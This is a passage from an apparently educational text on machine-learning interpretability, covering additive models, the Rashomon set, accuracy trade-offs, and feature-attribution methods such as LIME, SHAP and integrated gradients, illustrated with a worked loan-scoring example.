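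### Equally accurate models with different curves

Caruana and colleagues could edit the asthma term because the model's asthma effect was in that term. But when two inputs are closely related, the data may not determine how the effect is divided between them. Suppose that everyone in district D rents and everyone outside it owns a home. The lender could subtract 10 points for living in D, 10 points for renting, or 5 for each, and each applicant's score would be the same in all three versions. In the second version, the district term is the same for everyone, so an auditor who checked only that term would conclude that address plays no part.

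Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show the same problem in simulated data. They generated an outcome from three inputs, one of which was almost exactly the square of a fourth. A model that used the three true inputs had a typical error of 0.528. A model that used the fourth input in place of its approximate square had an error of 0.539. Random noise alone accounts for about 0.5, so both models were close to the best possible, but they show different inputs driving the outcome.

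The choice of training program can matter as much as the data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained several kinds of GAM on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend. They measured accuracy by how often a model ranked a random person who reoffended above a random person who did not. Three of the models scored between 74.2% and 74.5%, but one of them showed almost no effect of race and the other two showed a clear effect. For time spent in custody, one of those two had a flat curve and the other had a steep one.

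A variant of the EBM produced the model with the flat race curve. At each step, it improves the curve for the most useful input, whereas the ordinary EBM takes the inputs in turn. The variant can attribute a modest effect of race to related inputs, so Chang and colleagues recommend looking for bias with programs that spread effects over many inputs. They also found that the variant's loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 6% higher than the ordinary EBM's for Asian defendants and 0.5% higher overall, but the data included only 31 Asian defendants, too few to show much.

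According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation, a February 2024 release changed the default training so that it no longer simply takes the inputs in turn, and this may change the curves a reader sees. An auditor who wants to reproduce a curve therefore needs the software version and settings as well as the data.

Sharp steps in a curve also need checking. On intensive care records, the EBM's curve for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think this is because doctors treat patients more aggressively once their blood pressure passes these thresholds. The curve from a smoother type of GAM didn't show the dips. Yet when the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood pressure curve, the EBM's curve still had a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. The treatment explanation may be right, but confirming it would require treatment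 records.

For similar reasons, a patient cannot learn from a curve what would happen if she changed something. Caruana and colleagues point out that adding or removing other inputs and retraining the model would change the remaining curves, because the model relies on correlations. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several good models instead of one, so they can see which effects appear in all of them.

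### Unfamiliar inputs and long sums

A reader also has to know what each input means and how it was recorded. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, because hospital staff entered 0 when they did not measure the heart rate or assumed it was normal. No patients had recorded rates between 40 and 120, but the model's curve still covered that range. Someone who did not know this would believe that part of the curve was based on data from patients with ordinary heart rates.

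In the intensive care data, the predicted risk of death dropped sharply at a value of 332 on a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood. This happened because doctors rarely order the measurement for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. A developer who knows this can correct the data, but to anyone else the drop looks like a medical discovery. Engineers face the same difficulty. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) notes that a GA²M can be accurate and transparent even when an expert cannot justify its explanations from knowledge of the field.

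A model's size can also make it hard to read. Lipton distinguishes simulating a model, which means working through the whole calculation oneself in a reasonable time, from understanding its parts one by one. A doctor can simulate the sleep apnoea score. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which would be tedious to add up for each patient, but a doctor can inspect them all, and that was enough to find the asthma problem.

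Even a readable model is hard to inspect in full when it has thousands of terms. Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms, so instead of presenting them all, they sorted the terms by how much each contributed to one patient's risk and showed the top six. For a patient with a 93% predicted risk, the four largest contributions came from counts of earlier hospital stays. This explains one prediction well, but a dangerous term that affects only a few patients could go unnoticed unless someone happened to look at one of those patients.

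Pairwise terms make even small models harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a model of bicycle rentals in which the effect of the hour is spread over one curve and seven heat maps. In an online test, 25 people answered questions about how predictions change with the hour. They got 34% right using the curve and heat maps of a GA²M (an additive model with pairwise terms), and 54% right using the paper's own design, which draws separate curves for conditions such as working days and days off. The study was small, and everyone saw the two designs in the same order, so practice may explain part of the difference. But the 13 participants who rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning did no better than the whole group with the heat maps, getting 31% right.

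A person can also read every part of a model without seeing what decisions the parts produce together. Reading the loan model's terms does not reveal the one type of applicant whose decision depends on the district. An auditor can find that type by checking all eight cases by hand, but with 46 inputs a computer has to check the cases, even though a person can still read every term.

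## Whether an interpretable model costs accuracy

The researchers on the 1990s pneumonia project gave up some accuracy to get a model they could correct by hand. Many people assume that readable models are always less accurate. When DARPA announced its explainable AI programme, it illustrated this assumption with a chart that showed more accurate methods as harder to explain. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the chart has no units on its axes and is not based on data.

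Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants people to stop relying on black boxes for high-stakes decisions, even when a separate explanation is added afterward. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or its owner keeps it secret. She argues that high-stakes decisions need faithful explanations, that an explanation added afterward cannot be completely faithful, and that an equally accurate interpretable model often exists. She allows that some task might require a black box, but says she has not encountered one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

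### Faithful explanations and high-stakes decisions

The explanations Rudin has in mind come from a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, a lender with 10,000 applicants would send 1,000 of them an explanation of a decision the original did not make.

The lender could find those 1,000 by comparing the two models' outputs. But the two can also agree on an output for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The journalists' model would then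 predict the scores well and still be wrong about how COMPAS produced them. (COMPAS could be unfair to Black defendants either way.)

This premise is weaker against explanations that don't try to reproduce the whole model. "She would have got the loan at an address outside D" is completely true of the applicant who scored 40, and the lender can confirm it by running the model once. Rudin objects that such partial explanations leave out too much. A heat map, for example, may show which part of a photograph a network used, but not what the network did with that part. In one of her examples, the heat maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on a single photograph of a dog.

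Rudin argues for faithful explanations in high-stakes decisions partly because decision-makers need to know what a model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current charge is, so judges have to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. With an interpretable model, they would see at once that the seriousness of the charge wasn't included.

She also worries about typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With three facts, only 3% would. This is an argument for short models, since a readable model with 130 inputs would have the same problem.

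A hospital would have a strong reason to use a black box that identified more of the patients who were about to die, even without a faithful explanation. It therefore matters whether a readable model can be as accurate. Rudin reports that three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more from being able to read the models, which helped them find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where it came from.

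### The Rashomon set

Rudin and her colleagues have since tried to explain why an accurate readable model should exist so often. They start from the Rashomon set, which contains all models in a given class whose accuracy is nearly as good as the best. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set as

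R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is the class of models, L(f) is a model's error on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error the user will accept. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to the Rashomon set.

In the loan example, the eight kinds of applicant allow 2⁸ = 256 possible approval rules. Suppose the eight kinds are equally common, the lender's current rule is the most accurate, and the lender will accept 3 percentage points of extra error. If everyone the lender approves repays and everyone it refuses would have defaulted, changing the decision for any one kind of applicant adds 12.5 points of error, so the Rashomon set contains only the lender's rule.

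Now suppose that repayment is less predictable, and the lender's decision is right for only 60% of each kind of applicant. Reversing the decision for one kind makes it right for 40% of them, which adds 20 points of error for an eighth of the applicants, or 2.5 points overall. The set now contains nine rules, the original and eight that each change one decision.

One of the nine rules approves everyone with a clean payment record. It needs one question instead of three, and it differs from the lender's rule only for applicants in district D with below-median incomes and clean records. Using it lowers accuracy from 60% to 57.5%. When outcomes were fully predictable, the same simplification would have lowered accuracy by 12.5 points.

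A model that is "nearly as good" overall can be much worse for one group. In the example, the entire loss falls on one kind of applicant, for whom accuracy drops from 60% to 40%.

### Why a large set tends to contain a simple model

Semenova and colleagues treat models as points in a space, where two models are close if they give similar outputs. Suppose every complex model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance δ. If four non-overlapping balls of radius δ, each centred on a complex model, fit inside the set, then the set contains at least four simple models, one in each ball. A larger set has room for more balls, so this minimum is higher. The argument also requires that a small change in a model's outputs causes only a small change in its error.

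Semenova and colleagues consider an idealised case in which the simple models are drawn at random from 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are nearly as good as the best, a sample of 526 gives at least a 99% chance that the best simple model will perform about as well as the best complex one. If only 0.1% are that good, the sample has to contain 5,156 models. Real simple models are not a random sample, and they call the example artificial.

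No one can directly check whether the condition behind these figures holds, because it concerns a model's error on all future cases. The suggested indirect test is to run several standard methods on the data. If they all perform about equally well, a search for a simple model is probably worth the effort.

Noise makes a large set more likely, as in the loan example. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe another way this can happen, which depends on what analysts do:

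1. Unpredictable outcomes make a model's measured error vary more between samples.
2. A model that fits its training data well is then more likely to do badly on new data.
3. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. A larger share of the models in this class are nearly as good as the best, because allowing deeper trees adds bad ones faster than good ones. Some of the good ones may be simpler still.

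They tested parts of this account. On 14 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as they allowed deeper trees. On 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average when they randomly flipped up to a quarter of the labels. They acknowledge that the link between noise and the size of the set of good models rests mostly on such experiments, not tight mathematical guarantees.

Noise also helps explain why researchers have disagreed. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) answers Breiman's claim that simple models are usually less accurate. She thinks he mainly had in mind linear models and the trees grown by his own program, CART, which does not search for the best tree. A linear model cannot show the risk of reoffending falling with age and then levelling off, but a GAM can. When CART came out in 1984, computers were too slow to find the best small trees.

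### When a restriction costs accuracy

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) treat interpretability as a restriction that limits the training program to those models in a class that people consider interpretable. Without taking a side on how often good simple models exist, they split the error of the chosen model into two parts.

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. Restricting the class to interpretable models cannot lower it, because the larger class already contains those models. Estimation error is the extra error that results when the program, working from limited data, does not pick the best model. The restriction often lowers estimation error, because fewer of the available models fit chance patterns in the data.

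Suppose the best complex model has an error of 10% and the best readable one 12%. The table adds invented estimation errors, which shrink in proportion to the square root of the number of records.

| Training records | Complex model | Readable model | Effect of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 + 6 = 16% | 12 + 2 = 14% | gain |
| 2,000 | 10 + 3 = 13% | 12 + 1 = 13% | none |
| 50,000 | 10 + 0.6 = 10.6% | 12 + 0.2 = 12.2% | cost |

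So people who report a trade-off and people who report none can both be right about their own data. Dziugaite and colleagues count the Rashomon results among the cases where the best readable model is almost as good as the best complex one.

The readable model's advantage on small datasets can also disappear if the complex class contains a nearly perfect model. The complex class's estimation error can then shrink in inverse proportion to the number of records instead of its square root, so a hundred times more data would cut the error by a factor of 100 rather than 10. Nearly perfect models are possible only when outcomes have little noise, so this too suggests that requiring a readable model reduces accuracy most in those cases.

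A readable model can also take much longer to find. Consider a rule with three alternatives, such as "approve if (A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)". If a widely held belief in computer science is true, no fast program can always find a good rule of this form when the number of inputs is large. But the same rule can be written as eight conditions that must all hold, starting with "A or C or E". Programs can learn rules in this longer form quickly, though people will find them harder to read.

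### Comparisons on tables of data

In 2018 FICO, the US credit-scoring company, released borrowers' records for a competition to explain black-box models. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the organisers believed that no model of this data could be both interpretable and accurate.

An eight-layer neural network predicted loan defaults with 72.2% accuracy, boosted decision trees with 72.3%, logistic regression with 73.1%, and an additive model designed to be readable with 73.8%. A single decision tree with seven leaves, which a program found in about eight seconds, reached roughly 72%. The first four figures varied by about two points between test samples, so the additive model was no worse by any visible margin, but the figures don't show that it was better. The borrowers in the data also all seem to have been fairly risky,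 which made their outcomes hard to predict.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. The remaining difference could still matter to a hospital. The paper recommends starting with a simple model and measuring how much each increase in complexity improves performance.

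*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of generalized additive model (GAM) with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 datasets. It tested many settings for each model, in 68,500 runs, and concluded that interpretable models are not always less accurate on tabular data. A GAM may still be less accurate than the best black box on some datasets.

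The choice of interpretable model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. It did not include black boxes, so its results rank the interpretable methods against each other but do not show how their accuracy compares with that of black boxes.

On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) ranked first. It did not differ significantly from symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Ordinary linear models were among the weakest. Someone who compared a neural network only with a linear model could therefore wrongly attribute the linear model's poor accuracy to its interpretability.

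On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, as in lending, the EBM had a slight advantage, but the results of most other methods overlapped. Billa and colleagues could not predict from a dataset's features which method would perform best, so a lender would have to try several.

They also compared ordinary decision trees with those from GOSDT, the program that searches for the best small tree. GOSDT's trees were smaller but slightly less accurate, and took about a hundred times as long to train. This result is less favourable to GOSDT than the single comparison with CART described earlier.

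Some patterns don't fit a given kind of readable model. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on complicated interactions. Suppose the answer is yes whenever an odd number of three yes-or-no inputs are yes, and all eight combinations are equally common. No single input or pair of inputs helps predict the answer, so a GAM with pairwise terms would learn nothing. A tree with eight leaves could be right every time, and so could several kinds of complex model. Agreement among complex models is therefore a reason to look for a readable one, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular kind will work.

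### Whether people understand the simpler model better

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) found that people understood black boxes about as well as interpretable models on two public-policy problems. All the comparisons above rely on the assumption that people understand interpretable models better. The study asked people to predict a model's output, name its most important input, and say how well they felt they understood it. Bell and colleagues suggest that interpretable models have weaknesses of their own as explanations, and that extra information about a model may confuse people.

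This is a serious problem for the view that giving a user a readable model is enough, but it weakens Rudin's point about faithfulness less. The doctors on the pneumonia project could recognise that the model's asthma rule was dangerous without predicting its outputs in their heads. They did need the rule to be part of the model, so that correcting it would change the predictions.

The two positions also imply different tests. If the aim is for loan officers to anticipate decisions, a lender should test both kinds of model with its officers. If the aim is for experts to find and correct faults, the lender should plant known faults and see whether the experts find them.

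### Images, audio and language

The case for small readable models does not extend to images, audio and language. Rudin herself writes that enormously complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language. She attributes the difference to noise. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, so a credit model soon reaches the limit of what anyone can predict. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not random in this way, so a complex model can keep improving.

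The inputs differ too, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and moving a chair slightly to the left changes many of them, though the photograph still shows a chair. A GAM with one curve per pixel would therefore be useless in practice, even if people could in principle read it. Audio has the same problem, since one moment of a sound wave gives little information about which word someone spoke. In language, the effect of a word such as "not" depends on the words around it.

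No small readable model performs as well as large networks on these tasks, so some researchers have tried to make parts of the networks readable instead. Rudin argued in 2018 that designers could build some forms of interpretability into computer vision networks without losing accuracy.

One such design is the concept bottleneck, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A network first scores an image for concepts that people have chosen, and a second, simpler part uses only those scores to reach the answer. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. If the network wrongly detects a bone spur, a doctor can correct the score and see how the answer changes.

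Whether the bottleneck models lost accuracy depended on the task. On knee X-rays, they were about as accurate as ordinary networks. When identifying bird species from photographs, they were wrong 20% to 24% of the time, compared with about 17.5% for an ordinary network. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) reported that its design matched ordinary language models at classifying texts and sometimes beat them.

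These designs make only the last step readable. The part that turns pixels or words into concept scores is still a large network, and it can make mistakes for reasons nobody can see. If the scores are decimals instead of yes-or-no answers, the network can also pass on extra information through them. A score labelled "bone spur" might then partly reflect which hospital took the X-ray. Someone also has to choose the concepts, and leaving out an important one may lower accuracy.

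In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the inside of a language model easier to follow. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with nearly all of their weights forced to zero. A weight sets how strongly one part of the network affects another, so each part of these models had only a few connections. The researchers then removed everything a model did not need for one simple task, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in a computer program. The remaining circuit was small enough for a person to trace. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

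Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making sparse models larger improved the balance between ability and readability, but the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Leading language models are thousands of times larger. The researchers also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that people could study the ordinary model through the readable one. Those results were preliminary, and a sparse model used in this way is itself a post hoc explanation of the ordinary one.

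## Scoring the inputs of a complex model

When a model is too large to read, developers often explain it by feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share of one output. The loan formula is a good example to try first because anyone can check the numbers against it. The applicant in this example has an above-median income and a missed payment, lives in district D, and scores 20.

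Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods produce explanations of the same form:

g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here φ₀ is a starting value, zᵢ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φᵢ is the attribution of input i. The methods differ in how they set the φ's and in what counts as an absent input.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works on any model, because it only needs to run the model and never looks inside. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

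1. Make many altered copies of the case. For a text, remove random words. For a photograph, grey out random patches of similar pixels.
2. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs by minimising the sum of weight × (model's output − linear model's output)², using only a few inputs so that people can read the result.

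The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. On a laptop, explaining a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds with 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining a large image network's prediction for a single photograph took about ten minutes.

Tabular data needs a different first step. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) describes a version of LIME that draws its artificial rows from the overall distribution of the data, regardless of which case is being explained, so only the weights on those rows make the explanation local.

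Suppose LIME runs the loan formula once on each of the eight kinds of applicant, and D² is the number of answers that differ from our applicant's. No linear model can reproduce the extra 10-point penalty for both having missed a payment and living in D, so the fit spreads it over the other terms in a way that depends on σ.

| Weight of a copy | Start | Income | Missed payment | District | Total |
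|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all copies | 52.5 | +10 | −25 | −15 | 22.5 |
| Falls to a ninth with each changed answer | 58.1 | +10 | −29 | −19 | 20.1 |

The bottom row shows roughly how the score would change if one fact about this applicant changed. A clean record would raise her score by 30 points, and an address outside D would raise it by 20. The top row is a compromise between all eight kinds of applicant. Someone who sees only "missed payment: −25" cannot tell which of the two it describes, so the explanation should include the value of σ.

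Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. No linear model will be faithful if the complex model's output is strongly nonlinear even close to the case being explained. LIME may also remove the wrong pieces of the input. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, no patch of the photograph is the reason. The researchers suggest telling users how well the linear model fits the altered copies, so that users can at least see when the fit is bad. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear model with a more flexible one. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys the many variants. Because there are so many, an auditor who reads that a developer "used LIME" still has to ask which version and with what settings.

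### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. To apply them to a model, start from a reference case and change its inputs to the applicant's one at a time, noting how much the output moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which inputs have already changed, so the method averages over every possible order:

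φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i. Here n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S change before i does.

The reference is someone outside D with a below-median income and a clean record, who scores 50. The three inputs can be changed to hers in six orders. Adding the missed payment lowers the score by 20 points if the address is still outside D and by 30 if it has already changed. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so the average effect is −25. Changing the district lowers the score by 10 points before the missed payment is added and by 20 after, which averages −15. Changing the income always adds 10. The total is 50 + 10 − 25 −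 15 = 20, which is her score.

The figure of −25 comes from splitting the extra penalty equally between the two facts that jointly cause it. No change to her application would move her score by 25 points. A clean record would raise it by 30.

Lundberg and Lee favour Shapley values because no other attributions of this form have all three of the following properties. First, the attributions add up to the output, which LIME's do not always do (they totalled 22.5 in the top row above). Second, absent inputs get zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall. These properties determine how to divide a difference in scores once someone has chosen the reference.

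### Choosing the reference

Here are the Shapley values for the same applicant against three references. The last reference is the average over all eight kinds of applicant, assuming they are equally common.

| Reference | Reference score | Income | Missed payment | District |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, clean record, outside D | 50 | +10 | −25 | −15 |
| Low income, clean record, in D | 40 | +10 | −30 | 0 |
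| Average applicant | 37.5 | +5 | −13.75 | −8.75 |

The district contributes nothing in the middle row because the applicant and the reference both live in D, so it cannot explain any difference between them. Each row adds up to 20 and follows the formula exactly, but a lender who published only the middle row could make it seem that address had no effect.

An attribution therefore explains why an output differs from the output for a particular comparison case. Tim Miller found that people's questions work similarly, since people who ask "why this?" have some alternative in mind. "The district contributed −15" is incomplete without "compared with a similar person outside D who had a clean record and a lower income". In software, the reference is often a sample of past cases. The choice of sample also changes the attribution, but readers are less likely to notice it.

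### Approximating Shapley values

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every mixture of the applicant's values and the reference's. Three inputs give eight mixtures, and thirty give more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a family of methods that reduce this computation. The simplest method uses a random sample of the orders in which the inputs can be changed from the reference's values to the applicant's.

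Kernel SHAP runs LIME's regression with different weights. A mixture that keeps k of the applicant's n values gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of n. This weight is largest for mixtures that keep almost all of her values or almost none, while LIME favours only those that keep almost all. With these weights the regression gives the Shapley values themselves if it covers every mixture, and an estimate if it covers a sample. Other versions exploit the structure of one type of model. Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through the layers of a neural network, and Tree SHAP, which *midr* (2025) lists beside Kernel SHAP as a standard approximation, works on decision trees.

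### Integrated gradients and saliency maps

For neural networks, the gradient provides attributions with less computation. It measures how fast the output changes when each input changes by a tiny amount, and training software already computes similar quantities. Colouring each pixel of a photograph by its gradient produces a saliency map, a heat map that shows which pixels the output is most sensitive to.

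The gradient for an input can be zero even when that input affects the model's output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 and would be 0 if x were 0.

Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

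IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. To apply this to the loan formula, we can pretend that the three answers rise together from 0 to 1. At α, the gradient for the missed payment is −20 − 10α, which averages −25. For the district it is −10 − 10α, which averages −15, and for income it is always 10. These averages equal the Shapley values for the same baseline, and both sets add up to the whole difference in score.

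The two methods can also assign credit differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line between them x₁ is always smaller, so integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit. Shapley values give each input half, because the output doesn't rise until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. They chose integrated gradients for deep networks partly because it needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations, whereas Shapley values consider the inputs in different orders, and a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. They also argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. Others found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repaired the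 claim with four different sets of axioms.

For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is then zero for every black pixel, so a black patch, like the district, gets no attribution even if it determined the label.

### Inputs that never occur together

All these methods except the plain gradient run the model on artificial inputs, some of which could not exist. In the version of the loan example where everyone in D rents and everyone outside it owns a home, a method that changes one input at a time will query the model about homeowners in D. The loan formula gives them a sensible score, but a trained model's data would include no such people, so its output for them may be arbitrary. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* warns that this problem is worst when a model relies on interactions. It also notes that unrealistic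 inputs can be the right choice for finding out how the model behaves outside its data.

Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP avoids impossible applicants by filling in the missing inputs with values that fit the known ones. In practice, many approximations treat the inputs as independent instead, to save computation. But filling in values that fit can give weight to an input the model ignores. Suppose half the applicants are renters in district D, the other half are homeowners outside it, and the model uses only the address, giving a score of 40 in D and 50 elsewhere. The average score is 45. Learning that someone rents reveals that she lives in D, which lowers her expected score to 40, just as learning her address does. Her Shapley values are therefore −2.5 for the district and −2.5 for renting. If the software treats the inputs as independent, the values are −5 and 0. These correctly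 describe the model, but to compute them the software has to query it about renters outside D, who don't exist in this example.

Correlated inputs also make rankings unstable. A lender who retrains the model may get an equally accurate one that uses renting instead of the address. A faithful ranking would put the address first for one model and renting first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one of them. The lender can avoid this only by not ranking the two inputs against each other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general result: when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, has checked the proof's logic, but a lender still has to test whether its own retrained models swap one input for another.

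### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, which are on different scales. They cared whether the methods picked the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same signs. One regularly checked whether salary mattered more than credit score in loan approvals, and counted two explanations as disagreeing if they ranked the two inputs differently.

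The researchers turned these ideas into six measures and applied them to six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. The simplest measure is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. On a network trained to reproduce COMPAS risk labels from seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same word the same rank less than 10% of the time. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical orders. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

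Some of this disagreement is harmless. Suppose a model computes 2a + b, and a case has a = 1 and b = 5. The gradient ranks a first, because a small change in a has twice the effect of the same change in b. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero ranks b first, because b contributes 5 of the model's output of 7. Both rankings are correct. In the study, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad and disagreed strongly with integrated gradients, as one would expect if the gradient and integrated gradients measure different things.

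How people resolve these disagreements is more worrying. In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers compared conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on. When they saw a conflict, they chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, and would lead people to discard an explanation that showed a model doing something strange. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to settle them, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

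*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. Developers would then have fewer conflicts to resolve, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about what developers need to know.

### Maps that survive a scrambled network

In their randomisation check, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's parameters with random numbers to see whether its saliency maps changed. Two methods failed because their maps hardly changed. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from one of the network's late layers. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, the map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the pixel scores had changed, and when the pixels were ranked with signs included, their order had almost no relation to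 the original. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found a rank correlation near zero as soon as the last layer was random.

The bird remains visible because integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the input. Even random numbers multiplied by a picture of a bird on a black background produce a bird shape.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had learned nothing general about what a handwritten 0 looks like. Integrated-gradients maps for these networks still traced the digit, and an analyst judging by eye could have mistaken them for maps of a working network.

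*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of this check depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures that contained two objects and networks trained so that their answer depended on only one, so the correct map was known in advance. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop, one of the two methods that had failed it before, both highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. A failure on ordinary photographs may therefore be partly due to the photographs.

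Passing the randomisation test does not prove that a map is faithful either. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* reports that the maps of its new image model changed greatly when the model's parameters were randomised, and concludes that they show which parts of an image the model uses. The result shows only that the maps depend on the parameters, and a map could do so and still highlight the wrong region.

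### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Suppose a lender's model uses exact income. An applicant earns $30,000 and scores 40, and the reference applicant earns $20,000 and scores 50. They are otherwise identical, so income gets an attribution of −10. We can't tell from this attribution whether earning a little more would help her.

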